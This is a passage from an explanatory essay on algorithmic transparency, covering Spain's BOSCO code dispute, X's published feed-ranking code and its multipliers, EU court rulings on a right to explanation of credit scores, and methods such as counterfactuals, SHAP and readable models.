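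The judges wrote that public authorities must explain clearly how the algorithms behind their decisions work, and that this may require access to the source code. Civio quotes them as calling explainability a "growing public demand" and a guarantee against arbitrary or biased decisions. They also wrote that people can translate the operations in source code into human language. Such a translation would be useful for BOSCO, but not for the second bank's three lines.

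The judges told courts to weigh the competing interests in each case, so another agency could still keep its code secret if it proved a specific danger. It will be harder to do so with a general warning. Supporters of the ruling have sometimes overstated its reach. Civio wrote that it applies to any program that public administrations use and that affects citizens. FSFE (2026), which campaigns for free software, sees it as a precedent that makes the freedom to study such programs constitutionally necessary.

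### Waiting for the code

Civio still did not have BOSCO's code more than a year after the ruling, according to *Te van a deber muchas explicaciones*, its appeal for new members from about the start of December 2026. Civio is a party to the dispute and was asking for money, but it is well placed to know whether the code has arrived.

The state cited security and copyright to defend keeping BOSCO's code secret. Complexity would have been a poor excuse, because the program applies fixed rules, so its code and the applicant's data together can explain a refusal, much as they did at the first bank.

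Most applicants would never read the code, and the ministry could help them without publishing it. BOSCO could report the income it used, the size of the household and the limit it applied. Privacy is a reason not to show all of this to the electricity supplier, but the ministry could send it directly to the applicant. The couple with one child would see that they were 2,680 euros over the limit, or that someone had forgotten to enter the child. If the ministry published the code as well, Civio could check that the limit was right for everyone else.

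## The published code of X's recommendation feed

Civio needed a court order for BOSCO's code, but X, formerly Twitter, voluntarily published the code of a far larger system. This system chooses the posts on the "For You" page, which users see when they open the app. Twitter first released the code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. According to the programming blog Gorilla Sun, Musk said that day that the "acid test" was whether outsiders could work out, with reasonable accuracy, what the feed would probably show users.

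Anyone can guess in general terms what X's feed will show a user, such as posts about football for a football fan. It is much harder to explain why a particular user saw one post above another.

### What X released and withheld

The 2023 release contained about 323,000 lines of code in 4,541 files, according to a count in Sourcegraph's *Liveblog* (2023). Its main ranking model, a neural network with about 48 million weights, predicted how likely a user was to like a post, reply to it or report it. Twitter's documentation gave the multiplier for each prediction, such as 0.5 for a like, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and −369 for a report. The company withheld the model's weights, the training data and the code that recommends adverts.

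In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release highly redacted but saw no sign that the published parts were fake. A deeper limit, which Arvind Narayanan identified in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that the code does not directly specify how to rank tweets, because models learn that from records of users' past engagement.

Musk had promised regular updates to the published code. RepositoryStats counted 30 sets of changes, but the last was about a year old by then. Social Media Today's claim that no updates ever came is therefore slightly unfair.

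On 10 January 2026, in a post quoted by PPC Land (2026), Musk promised to release the code of a new algorithm within seven days, including all the code that recommends adverts, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed. The code came out on 20 January. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, describes it as readable but not runnable, with no trained weights and no advertising logic. The next big update came on 15 May, when four updates were already due. It added the code that places adverts among the posts and a small trained model for people to experiment with.

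In July Musk wrote that X would open its entire codebase "with no exceptions" once it had finished a security review. The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) adds that X would invite outside reviewers to check that the published code matched what ran on its servers.

X released more code on 13 August. This release was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one and included the multipliers, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. It was still incomplete, because X withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X said spammers would exploit them, which is a sensible reason.

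| | March 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weights | No | No | Small model only | Not those of the live feed |
| Training data | No | No | No | Synthetic examples |
| Advertising code | No | No | Placement of adverts | Placement of adverts |

### How a post gets its score

The documentation that X (2026) published with the May version describes a process that goes roughly like this:

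```
collect recent posts from accounts the viewer follows
add posts from strangers that the viewer may like
remove duplicates, posts already seen and posts from blocked accounts
for each post left, predict the chance of each action the viewer could take
multiply each chance by its multiplier and add up the results
adjust the scores, sort the posts and remove any that visibility rules forbid
```

For the second line, a model represents the viewer as one list of numbers and each post as another. It multiplies the numbers in matching places, adds up the products, and picks the posts with the highest totals. If a viewer's list were (2, 1), a post with (3, 0) would score 6 and one with (0, 4) would score 4. The real lists are far longer, and training sets the numbers.

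The predictions in the fourth line come from Phoenix, a transformer adapted from Grok. It uses the viewer's history of likes, replies and other actions to estimate what the viewer would do with each post. Outsiders would need Phoenix's weights to study its internal computations, as researchers have done with chess networks and language models.

Suppose that the feed is choosing between a holiday photo and an angry political post by a stranger. All the numbers here are invented, and the real system predicts many more actions:

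| Action | Multiplier | Chance for photo | Product | Chance for angry post | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Report | −100 | 0.0001 | −0.01 | 0.0002 | −0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.19 | | 0.32 |

The angry post ranks first because of the replies it may attract. If the multiplier for replies were 2 instead of 10, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.11 to the angry post's 0.08. The January code lacked the multipliers, so anyone who had only that code could not have known which post would rank first.

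The table resembles the one for the second bank's loan decision, but the bank started with facts such as the applicant's income, while each entry here is a prediction. The code multiplies 0.03 by 10, but nothing in it explains why the chance of a reply is 0.03. The viewer may have argued under similar posts last week, or people with similar histories may tend to reply to this author. The answer depends on Phoenix's weights and the viewer's history, and X has published neither.

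X says in its documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This probably makes the system easier to maintain, but it leaves less of the ranking in code that people can read.

### Reading the multipliers

The August release gave some of the values that outsiders previously had to guess. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's account of reading the code with AI, lists multipliers of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the same figures in Russian. With these values, the photo scores 0.077 and the angry post scores 0.123.

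X then adjusts the sum to get the final score. It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, which lowers the angry post's score to 0.092. It also reduces the score of an author's second post to 62.5 per cent and the third to 43.75 per cent, with a minimum of 25 per cent for later posts. Another step rearranges posts to make the feed more varied. A post's place in the feed therefore depends partly on which other posts are available, even though Phoenix scores each one separately.

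If the viewer and the photographer follow each other, X adds 15 to the multiplier for replies to the photo, making it 20. The photo then scores 0.227 and easily wins. A reader can work all this out from the published code, given the probabilities.

The formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. Many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The day after the release, X's developers added a comment to the code explaining the distinction and noting that the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. On average, then, the report term takes away less than half of what the like term adds.

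Antipov reports another comment that mass reporting is not a simple way to destroy someone's reach. JOPR cautions that coordinated reports could still affect the model's training or moderation systems outside the formula.

### The case for publishing

The 2023 release lacked the weights, so *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) is too generous in saying it made the ranking system "publicly auditable". Readers of the code still found things that users had good reason to know.

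JOPR found separate visibility rules for followers and strangers. A post can disappear from strangers' feeds because a filter flags it as possible spam, while the author's followers still see it. This could plausibly explain some complaints of shadowbanning, which is reducing an account's reach without telling its owner. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* describes a step that predicts the viewer's gender and assigns the prediction a confidence score.

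Another reader of the code may have found a gap in Under the Hood, X's new transparency tool. The tool lets some users download the labels that could have limited the visibility of their accounts or posts in the past month. According to Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled*, the code exempts certain accounts from a label but can still give their replies a ranking score of zero, so the tool would have no label to show them. This is one blogger's unconfirmed reading, but code review is good at finding this kind of mismatch, and it found one in New York's DNA software.

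The 2023 code caused more controversy because it contained labels called "author_is_elon", "author_is_democrat" and "author_is_republican". A month before its release, the newsletter Platformer had reported that engineers had greatly increased the reach of Musk's posts, so people suspected that the first label was used to do this. Twitter said it used the labels only to gather statistics, and removed them from the published code. Anil Dash, who ran the software company Glitch, told Fortune (2023) that the truth about the labels was probably boring, though he called the release misleading because it was incomplete. A label that only counts Musk's posts doesn't increase their reach, but the published code could not show what engineers did with the counts.

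X deserves some credit for publishing parts of its recommendation code. No other major social network had done so when Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported on the January release. The researchers in that article objected that X had not provided the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand the platform. The August release addressed part of the objection by including the multipliers. Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, said he wanted the public to be able to answer "Why am I seeing this post?" To do that, a user would also need the probabilities that Phoenix calculated for the post, but Under the Hood reports only labels.

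### What experiments on the feed found

X lets users switch from the For You feed to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this option in a 2023 experiment, published in Nature. They recruited 4,965 active users in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Participants answered surveys before and after, and a browser extension collected posts from their feeds, according to a summary from Nature Asia.

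Participants who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one during the experiment became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. (The blog post *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* quotes both figures.) Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the opposite direction.

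What the users did explains the difference. The algorithm showed them more conservative posts, more posts by political activists, and fewer posts from traditional news outlets. Some began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, according to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works. Their chronological feeds therefore included accounts that the algorithm had led them to. Reading the code would not have revealed this, because it depends on people's reactions to the feed as well as on the program.

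The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the feed caused the changes. The effects were on opinions about current issues, and the researchers found no effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The experiment also tested the algorithm of 2023, which X has since replaced. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found in simulations that the chronological feed reduced engagement in most months but increased it in about a third, so a result from one period may not hold in another.

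A study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences comes closer to explaining how the formula affects users. Ziv Epstein of Stanford and his colleagues asked 715 American users about their values in September and October 2024, and collected posts from both of their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to reflect their values, but the algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions but seemed to influence the feed disproportionately. Users who identified as Democrats often replied to posts they disagreed with and then received more such posts.

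The study observed users without assigning them to feeds at random, so its evidence about causes is weaker. Epstein did not know why the pattern was stronger among Democrats. The pattern still fits the published formula well, because a multiplier that favours replies applies equally to angry and friendly ones. Anyone could have suspected this problem from the 2023 documentation, but the study adds evidence that people reply to posts they dislike often enough for it to matter.

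*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), an audit with similar difficulties, compared how often 436 politicians posted with how often they appeared in the For You feed. Green politicians wrote 23.3 per cent of the posts but accounted for only 5.2 per cent of the appearances, while the far-right AfD appeared more than any other party. The audit doesn't show whether X favoured the AfD or whether the party's posts attracted more likes and reposts, which the formula rewards.

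Accounts run by AI agents could make such audits cheaper. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a design in which each agent browses both feeds from the same account, so differences between users cannot explain the result. But what an agent does in one feed may change what X shows it in the other.

Even complete access to a recommendation system might not reveal why it behaves as it does. Twitter's own researchers found in an experiment published in 2021 (Huszár et al.) that the algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the left in six of seven countries. They used the company's internal data on nearly two million users but did not establish why this happened.

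### Whether X runs the code it published

All of these readings depend on the published program being the one that builds the feed. Messing's impression in 2023 was reassuring, but even an experienced reader's impression can't confirm this. Outsiders also can't compile the code and compare it with the program X runs, because they can't see X's servers.

Outside researchers trained and ran the Phoenix scoring system themselves before the August release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This shows that the published code works, but not that X uses it. The reviewers Musk promised in July were supposed to check whether X does, but accounts of the August release don't mention any inspection of the servers.

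Even if the published code exactly matched the code X runs, it would not fully explain a user's feed. Antipov notes that some settings depend on which experimental group a user belongs to, so two people may get different results from the same program. X also stores scored posts for three minutes, so a user who refreshes the page in that time may see a feed based on the earlier scores. To explain what one person saw, X would need a record of the run that produced that person's feed.

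### Proofs that a company followed its own rule

"Accountable Algorithms", a 2017 paper by Joshua Kroll and co-authors, describes a way to check a company's conduct with two tools from cryptography, without making the company publish everything.

To make a cryptographic commitment, the company takes the file that contains its rule, adds a long random number, and runs both through a function that produces a short string of characters. It publishes the string and keeps the file private. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the company can't later produce a different file that gives the same string. The random number stops outsiders from discovering a simple rule by trying every likely version until one matches.

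A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green one, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be right only half the time, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red. Cryptographers can construct such proofs about the steps of a computation.

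The second bank could use both tools. It would publish a commitment to its code and weights before anyone applied for a loan. With each refusal, it would send a proof that the committed weights, applied to the applicant's data, gave a total below 1.5. The applicant could then be sure the bank had not changed the weights for her, but the proof would not give her a reason for the refusal.

Kroll and his co-authors call this property procedural regularity, meaning that the same announced procedure applies to everyone. The method can also prove other precise statements about a rule, such as that it ignores the applicant's sex. It cannot prove that the rule is wise or that the bank's records are correct. It can prove that the rule is fair only after somebody has defined fairness precisely enough to test.

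X would find the method harder to use than the bank would. It would need a new commitment whenever it retrained Phoenix or changed a multiplier. The proof would have to cover the filters and the selection of candidates, because a proof of only the weighted sum would not show whether X had dropped a post beforehand. Proofs about neural networks also take far more computing power than running the networks. Daniel Kang and colleagues nevertheless proposed such proofs for Twitter's ranking model in April 2023, shortly after the first release. X could use less computing power by proving only a random sample of feeds, provided that outsiders chose the sample.

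### Kroll on inscrutability as an excuse

Kroll argued in a 2018 paper, "The Fallacy of Inscrutability", that no system is too complicated for someone to answer for. Whoever operates a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and others can ask for the evidence behind that decision. People can also judge a system by its design, its goals and its results, even if nobody can follow every calculation.

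X's conduct supports him. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded to Epstein's study by saying that the company had known angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. X did not need to explain any single prediction to know this. It changed a number to give replies to friends' posts what Bier called a "15x boost", and he said ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

The published code shows what appears to be the same change, but the multiplier rises from 5 to 20, a fourfold increase, not a fifteenfold one. That outsiders can see this discrepancy is a small point in favour of publishing the code. They can check Bier's larger claim, about the drop in ragebait, only with data on what users saw before and after the change.

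### The European fine

The European Commission fined X 120 million euros on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission found that X misled users with its blue checkmark, which anyone could buy without X meaningfully verifying their identity, that its public archive of adverts was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. None of these grounds concerned secret ranking code.

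Releasing the feed's code the following month therefore remedied none of the three failings the Commission had punished. The Commission was investigating the recommendation system separately, and in January 2026 it extended that investigation to X's switch to Grok-based ranking. The restriction on researchers is the failing that matters most for understanding the feed. The browser-extension experiments depended on thousands of volunteers who let researchers collect what X had shown them.

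## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

Most of X's users could not use its ranking formula to explain their feeds, even if X gave them every number in it. In a case that began in Austria, the EU's highest court considered whether a formula counts as an explanation. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her as not creditworthy enough. She asked the firm behind the check how it had reached that result.

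She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. A right to an explanation appears only in the regulation's preamble, which isn't binding. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no such right existed.

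### What the credit firm told her

The Court of Justice of the European Union calls the customer CK in its judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Dun & Bradstreet, the firm that scored her, told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to tell her more, but it went to court and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. It lost in October 2019 but still told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough.

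Knowing that facts have "equal weight" explains little about a decision. In an invented example, a firm awards up to 100 points each for a person's age, sex and address, then takes the average. A woman with 30 points for age, 90 for sex and 60 for address scores 60. She can't tell from the equal weights that her age lowered her score, or whether everyone between 18 and 25 gets the same 30 points.

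CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to tell her. The expert required at least the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which people get the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The SAFE Finance Blog restates these requirements in machine-learning terms and separates an explanation of the whole model from the values for one person. At the second bank in the loan example, these would be the column of weights and the column of the applicant's figures.

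CK had good reason to want a check. The information she had received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet she had been refused the contract because of the firm's actual assessment.

### Why a formula was not enough

In February 2025, the judges ruled that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which must be concise and intelligible. They considered the article's wording, context and purpose, and reasoned that people can't properly give their view of an automated decision or contest it, as the GDPR allows, unless they understand the reasons for it.

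The judges wrote that a complex formula, which is much like source code, fails this test, as does a detailed description of every step, which is much like a trace. The firm must instead explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how, and complexity does not excuse it from doing so. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might consider it enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. They also required the firm to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable score it had reported to her.

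The judges were right that a formula explains little to most customers, but it can also be used to check an explanation. If the firm told CK that her address had counted against her most, she would understand the statement but not know whether it was true. The expert's list would have helped her check. The judges wrote that she could use another part of Article 15 to check that her data were correct, but they did not say that she could demand everything needed to verify the calculation herself.

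Someone else may be able to verify the explanation for the customer. A firm that considers part of it a trade secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judges rejected an Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. In New Jersey, Corey Pickett's own expert was to see the secret code under a protective order, whereas under the European arrangement an official may be the only outsider who sees the secret material.

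The Court of Justice of the European Union does not decide the dispute itself, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Vienna court had to decide what CK would receive.

### How national courts have applied the ruling

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association to draw the agencies' attention to it. That August, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against an agency that had denied making automated decisions. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the judges held that calculating a score is an automated decision if other companies rely substantially on the score.

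PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the most detailed application, a case from Wiesbaden in Germany. In 2018 an applicant asked TeamBank for a 5,000-euro loan. SCHUFA, a credit agency with data on almost every adult in Germany, gave the applicant a score of 85.96 per cent. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. SCHUFA answered the applicant's questions with a general list of the kinds of data it uses.

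In November 2025 the Wiesbaden judges ordered the regional data protection authority to make SCHUFA explain its score. SCHUFA must rank the facts by their influence on the score, describe how changing them would alter it, and explain why 85.96 per cent counted as high risk. It may keep its formula and its statistical comparison groups secret. The judges allowed an appeal.

This right depends on a condition that many people will struggle to prove. In 2023, in an earlier case also about SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if it plays a determining role in what another company does. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts then disagreed about what evidence was needed. A court in Bayreuth presumed that the score had been decisive because of SCHUFA's central place in the market, and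 awarded the claimant 3,000 euros. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg required specific proof that the score had determined the particular decision.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has also taken the stricter view. A mail-order company looked up a customer's credit rating in 2019. A lower court held that the credit agency owed the customer an explanation, because a bad rating could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or in instalments. The higher court overturned this ruling in June 2026 because nobody had established that the company had made such a decision about this customer.

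That is a reasonable reading of a rule about decisions, but it disadvantages some people. CK could point to a refusal, whereas a woman who wants to know why her score is low before she applies for a flat may have no right to ask under this provision. A shopper may not realise that a website won't let her pay by invoice because of a score.

On the same day, the same court ruled that general economic statistics used in calculating a score are not personal data, so people can't demand them under the ordinary right of access. A woman's score is her personal data, but the rate of unpaid debts across her region probably isn't, even if it helped determine her score. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* notes that the judges did not decide whether an agency must disclose such statistics when it explains its logic.

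### Counterfactual explanations of a credit score

The Court of Justice's suggestion about different data resembles a proposal that Wachter and Mittelstadt had made with Chris Russell in "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" (2018). They wanted companies to tell people the smallest change to their data that would have changed the decision. To find it, a program looks for the altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

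λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, f(x′) is the score for the altered data, y′ is the score she needed, and d is the distance between the real and altered data. The program raises λ until the new score is close enough to y′. To make changes in euros and missed payments comparable, d divides each change by how much that fact typically varies between people.

The woman who applied to the second bank scored 1.32 and needed 1.5. Any one of four changes would have been enough (the typical variations are invented):

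| Change | New total | Typical variation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning 225 euros more a month | 1.50 | 500 euros | 0.45 |
| One missed payment fewer | 1.82 | 1 payment | 1.00 |
| Living at her address 0.6 years longer | 1.50 | 4 years | 0.15 |
| Applying by day | 1.72 | 1 | 1.00 |

By this measure, the bank should tell her about her address. If the typical variation in years at an address were one instead of four, the distance for the address change would rise to 0.60, and the bank should tell her about her income instead. Which change is "smallest" therefore depends partly on how somebody chose to measure distance.

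All four statements are true, so the bank can choose which to give. If it expects complaints about its night-time rule, it can mention her address and leave out the hour. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested offering people several counterfactuals. That works for four facts, but a list covering hundreds of facts and their combinations would be as hard to use as the formula.

Some of the advice is also useless to her. She can't undo a missed payment, and in other cases the deciding fact may be a date of birth. Even sensible advice can fail because one change brings another. She might find a job that pays 225 euros more, but in another town. Her income would then add 2.10 to the total instead of 1.92, but her years at her address would fall to zero. Her new total would be 1.20, worse than before. The bank may also have retrained its model by the time she reapplies.

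None of the four statements would show her whether the rule is fair, either. Even if she would have got the loan by applying in the afternoon, it may be wrong to judge borrowers by the hour they apply. Wachter and her co-authors acknowledged a related limit. If changing only a person's race would have changed the decision, then race affected it, but a counterfactual that doesn't mention race doesn't show that race was irrelevant. The hour of an application could be a proxy for shift work, which may be more common in one group than another.

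### Explanations that rank the facts

Feature-attribution methods give each fact a share of the result, which produces the kind of ranking the Wiesbaden judges asked for. One such method, LIME, can give doctors a short list of reasons for a diagnosis. Another, SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a prize among players who won it together. SHAP adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one causes.

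The averaging matters when facts interact. Say a bank takes off 0.2 only if an applicant has missed a payment and applied at night. Whichever fact is added second accounts for the whole loss, so SHAP averages the two orders and gives each fact −0.1.

An attribution also depends on whom the method compares the applicant with. The average applicant to the second bank might earn 2,800 euros, have 0.2 missed payments and three years at the same address, and apply at night one time in ten. That gives a score of 3.00. Another applicant barely qualified, with exactly 1.50. He earns 2,500 euros, has missed one payment, has only just moved in, and applied by day. Here is how the woman who scored 1.32 differs from each of them:

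| Fact | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with the one who barely qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| Missed payments | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Years at her address | −0.60 | +0.30 |
| Sent at night | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Total | −1.68 | −0.18 |

Both columns are correct. In the first, her short time at her address is the main problem. In the second, it counts in her favour and the hour is the main problem. A ranking from SCHUFA would therefore mean little unless SCHUFA also said which comparison it had used.

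With more complicated models, different attribution methods can give conflicting explanations. In "The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and co-authors applied six methods to the same models and found that they often disagreed about which facts mattered most, in what order, and sometimes whether a fact counted for or against the result. The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, 84 per cent of whom had run into such disagreements at work. Many had no principled way to resolve them.

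Twenty-five interviews is a small number, but the measured disagreements don't depend on the interviews. The disagreements don't prove that any one method is wrong, because two methods may measure different things, as the two columns do. But a company can often find a respectable method that gives the ranking it prefers. Researchers can test an attribution graph of a language model by intervening in the model, but a bank's customer can't do anything similar.

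### Rules for AI systems and public bodies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

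Under this article, CK would ask the phone company that used the score for an explanation, not the firm that calculated it. The company would have to give one even if a clerk confirmed each refusal, because the decision needn't be fully automated. But the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. The Act also excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so it probably doesn't cover BOSCO, and it might not cover a score that is an average of a few facts.

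Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for other systems. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act and seems to have kept its original date, but it depends on the postponed rules to define what is high-risk, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

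The Act treats source code as a last resort. Under Article 74, a national regulator can get the code of a high-risk system only by making a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The regulator must also have already tried tests and audits based on the developer's data and documents and found them insufficient.

That order makes sense for the second bank, whose code contains almost nothing of interest. It would have worked badly for New York's DNA program, because a regulator might have found no reason in the laboratory's tests and documents to ask for the code.

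Article 92 lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, including their source code. The Commission can do this if the developer's documents do not show whether a model complies, or if the Commission is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. This power has applied since 2 August 2026. Running and testing a language model will probably be more useful to the Commission than reading its code.

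France has stricter rules for decisions by public bodies. A 2016 law entitles citizens to the parameters that an algorithm applied to their case and, where appropriate, the weights. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, added that officials must understand an algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, clearly and in detail, how they applied it to that person's case. They therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. They also may not base one solely on an algorithm if a protected secret prevents them from disclosing how it works.

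If a French benefits office used the second bank's program and let it retrain every night, the weight for late applications could move from −0.1 to −0.4 without anyone noticing, so the office could not rely on that program alone. It might satisfy this part of the ruling by retraining once a year and having an official test and approve the new weights. But an official can approve a file of a billion weights without being able to explain any of the resulting decisions. For large models, the duty to explain in detail looks harder to meet.

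### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks decisions that seriously affect people should be made with models people can read, rather than complicated models that are explained afterwards. In "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions" (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, one customer in ten gets a false explanation, and nobody can tell her that it is false.

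Her evidence on credit comes from a 2018 competition run by FICO, the company behind America's best-known credit score. FICO supplied data on about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes, and invited entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team built a readable model instead. It combined related facts, such as late payments, into smaller scores that a user could inspect, then combined those into an estimate of risk. The team reported that the model was about as accurate as the black boxes they tried, and FICO gave them an award.

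This is good evidence against a bank's claim that it needs an unreadable model. But it comes from one dataset, in which every column already meant something to a lender. By contrast, the input in Go is only a pattern of stones, and nobody has written a readable program that plays as well as KataGo.

SCHUFA provided a much larger test in 2026, when it introduced a new score. According to PPC Land, the score replaces more than 250 possible factors with 12 criteria. The points for each criterion are published, so anyone can add them up. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, collects complaints about the score from March to May.

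Several people had worked out which factors lowered their scores but couldn't see why those factors should matter. One lost points for switching to cheaper providers. Another asked what his home had to do with his finances. A 22-year-old objected that ordinary circumstances of being young counted as risks. A man who said he had over 300,000 euros at hand and no debts scored 695, and felt that the score damaged him. Others still couldn't tell which factors had lowered their scores, and got only general replies when they asked SCHUFA.

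The federation chose striking cases and warns that they don't show how common such problems are. The cases do suggest that a readable score can show people the rule and its result for them without giving the reason for the rule. For example, a table of points can show that moving house lowers a score. The man who asked about his home would need SCHUFA's statistics on past customers to learn whether people who have just moved pay less reliably. But he could at least object to the criterion, because he knew about it.

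### When opacity is a choice

SCHUFA had defended its secrecy for years before it announced the open score in April 2025. The Wiesbaden judges counted the announcement against SCHUFA, because they saw no plausible reason to leave the applicant's old score unexplained when the company was about to publish how the new one worked.

In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the law professor Ignacio Cofone examines nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Journalists found that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predictions. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed.

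Out of 10,000 patients, that would mean fewer than 20 appeals and about 18 successes. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figures don't show that nine in ten of all refusals were wrong, but they gave the company good reason to check a sample of the refusals that weren't appealed. Anyone could have concluded this without seeing the code. In March 2026 a federal court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over policies, training materials and staff performance records, but did not order it to publish its source code.

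Cofone also answers the common objection that disclosure helps people game a system. People can game a criterion only if they can easily meet it without becoming more deserving. Someone who pays her bills on time to improve her score has become a better borrower. But if the second bank disclosed its night-time rule, applicants would all apply by day without becoming any more likely to repay. The risk of gaming, which is the bank's best argument for secrecy, is therefore a reason to hide the part of its model that is hardest to defend.

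The essay applies a theory that Cofone and Strandburg developed together, so neither work independently supports the other. In what economists call a principal-agent problem, an agent acts on behalf of a principal but has interests of its own. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and the companies and agencies that use algorithms as its agents. An agent can use secrecy to hide choices that benefit itself.

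A lender, for example, may lose the whole sum if it approves someone who won't repay, but loses only some interest if it refuses someone who would have. It therefore has reason to tolerate many wrong refusals, even though each one denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Cofone and Strandburg would look at how a system's mistakes are distributed, which a company can report without revealing its formula. If the mistakes were mostly of one kind, or fell mostly on one group of people, the law would presume that the company had to disclose more unless it could justify keeping its secret.

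The proposal puts the burden on the party that has the information, but it is difficult to apply to loans. A bank knows which of its borrowers failed to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. To measure how often it wrongly rejects people, it would have to lend to some of them anyway or find out whether they repaid other lenders.

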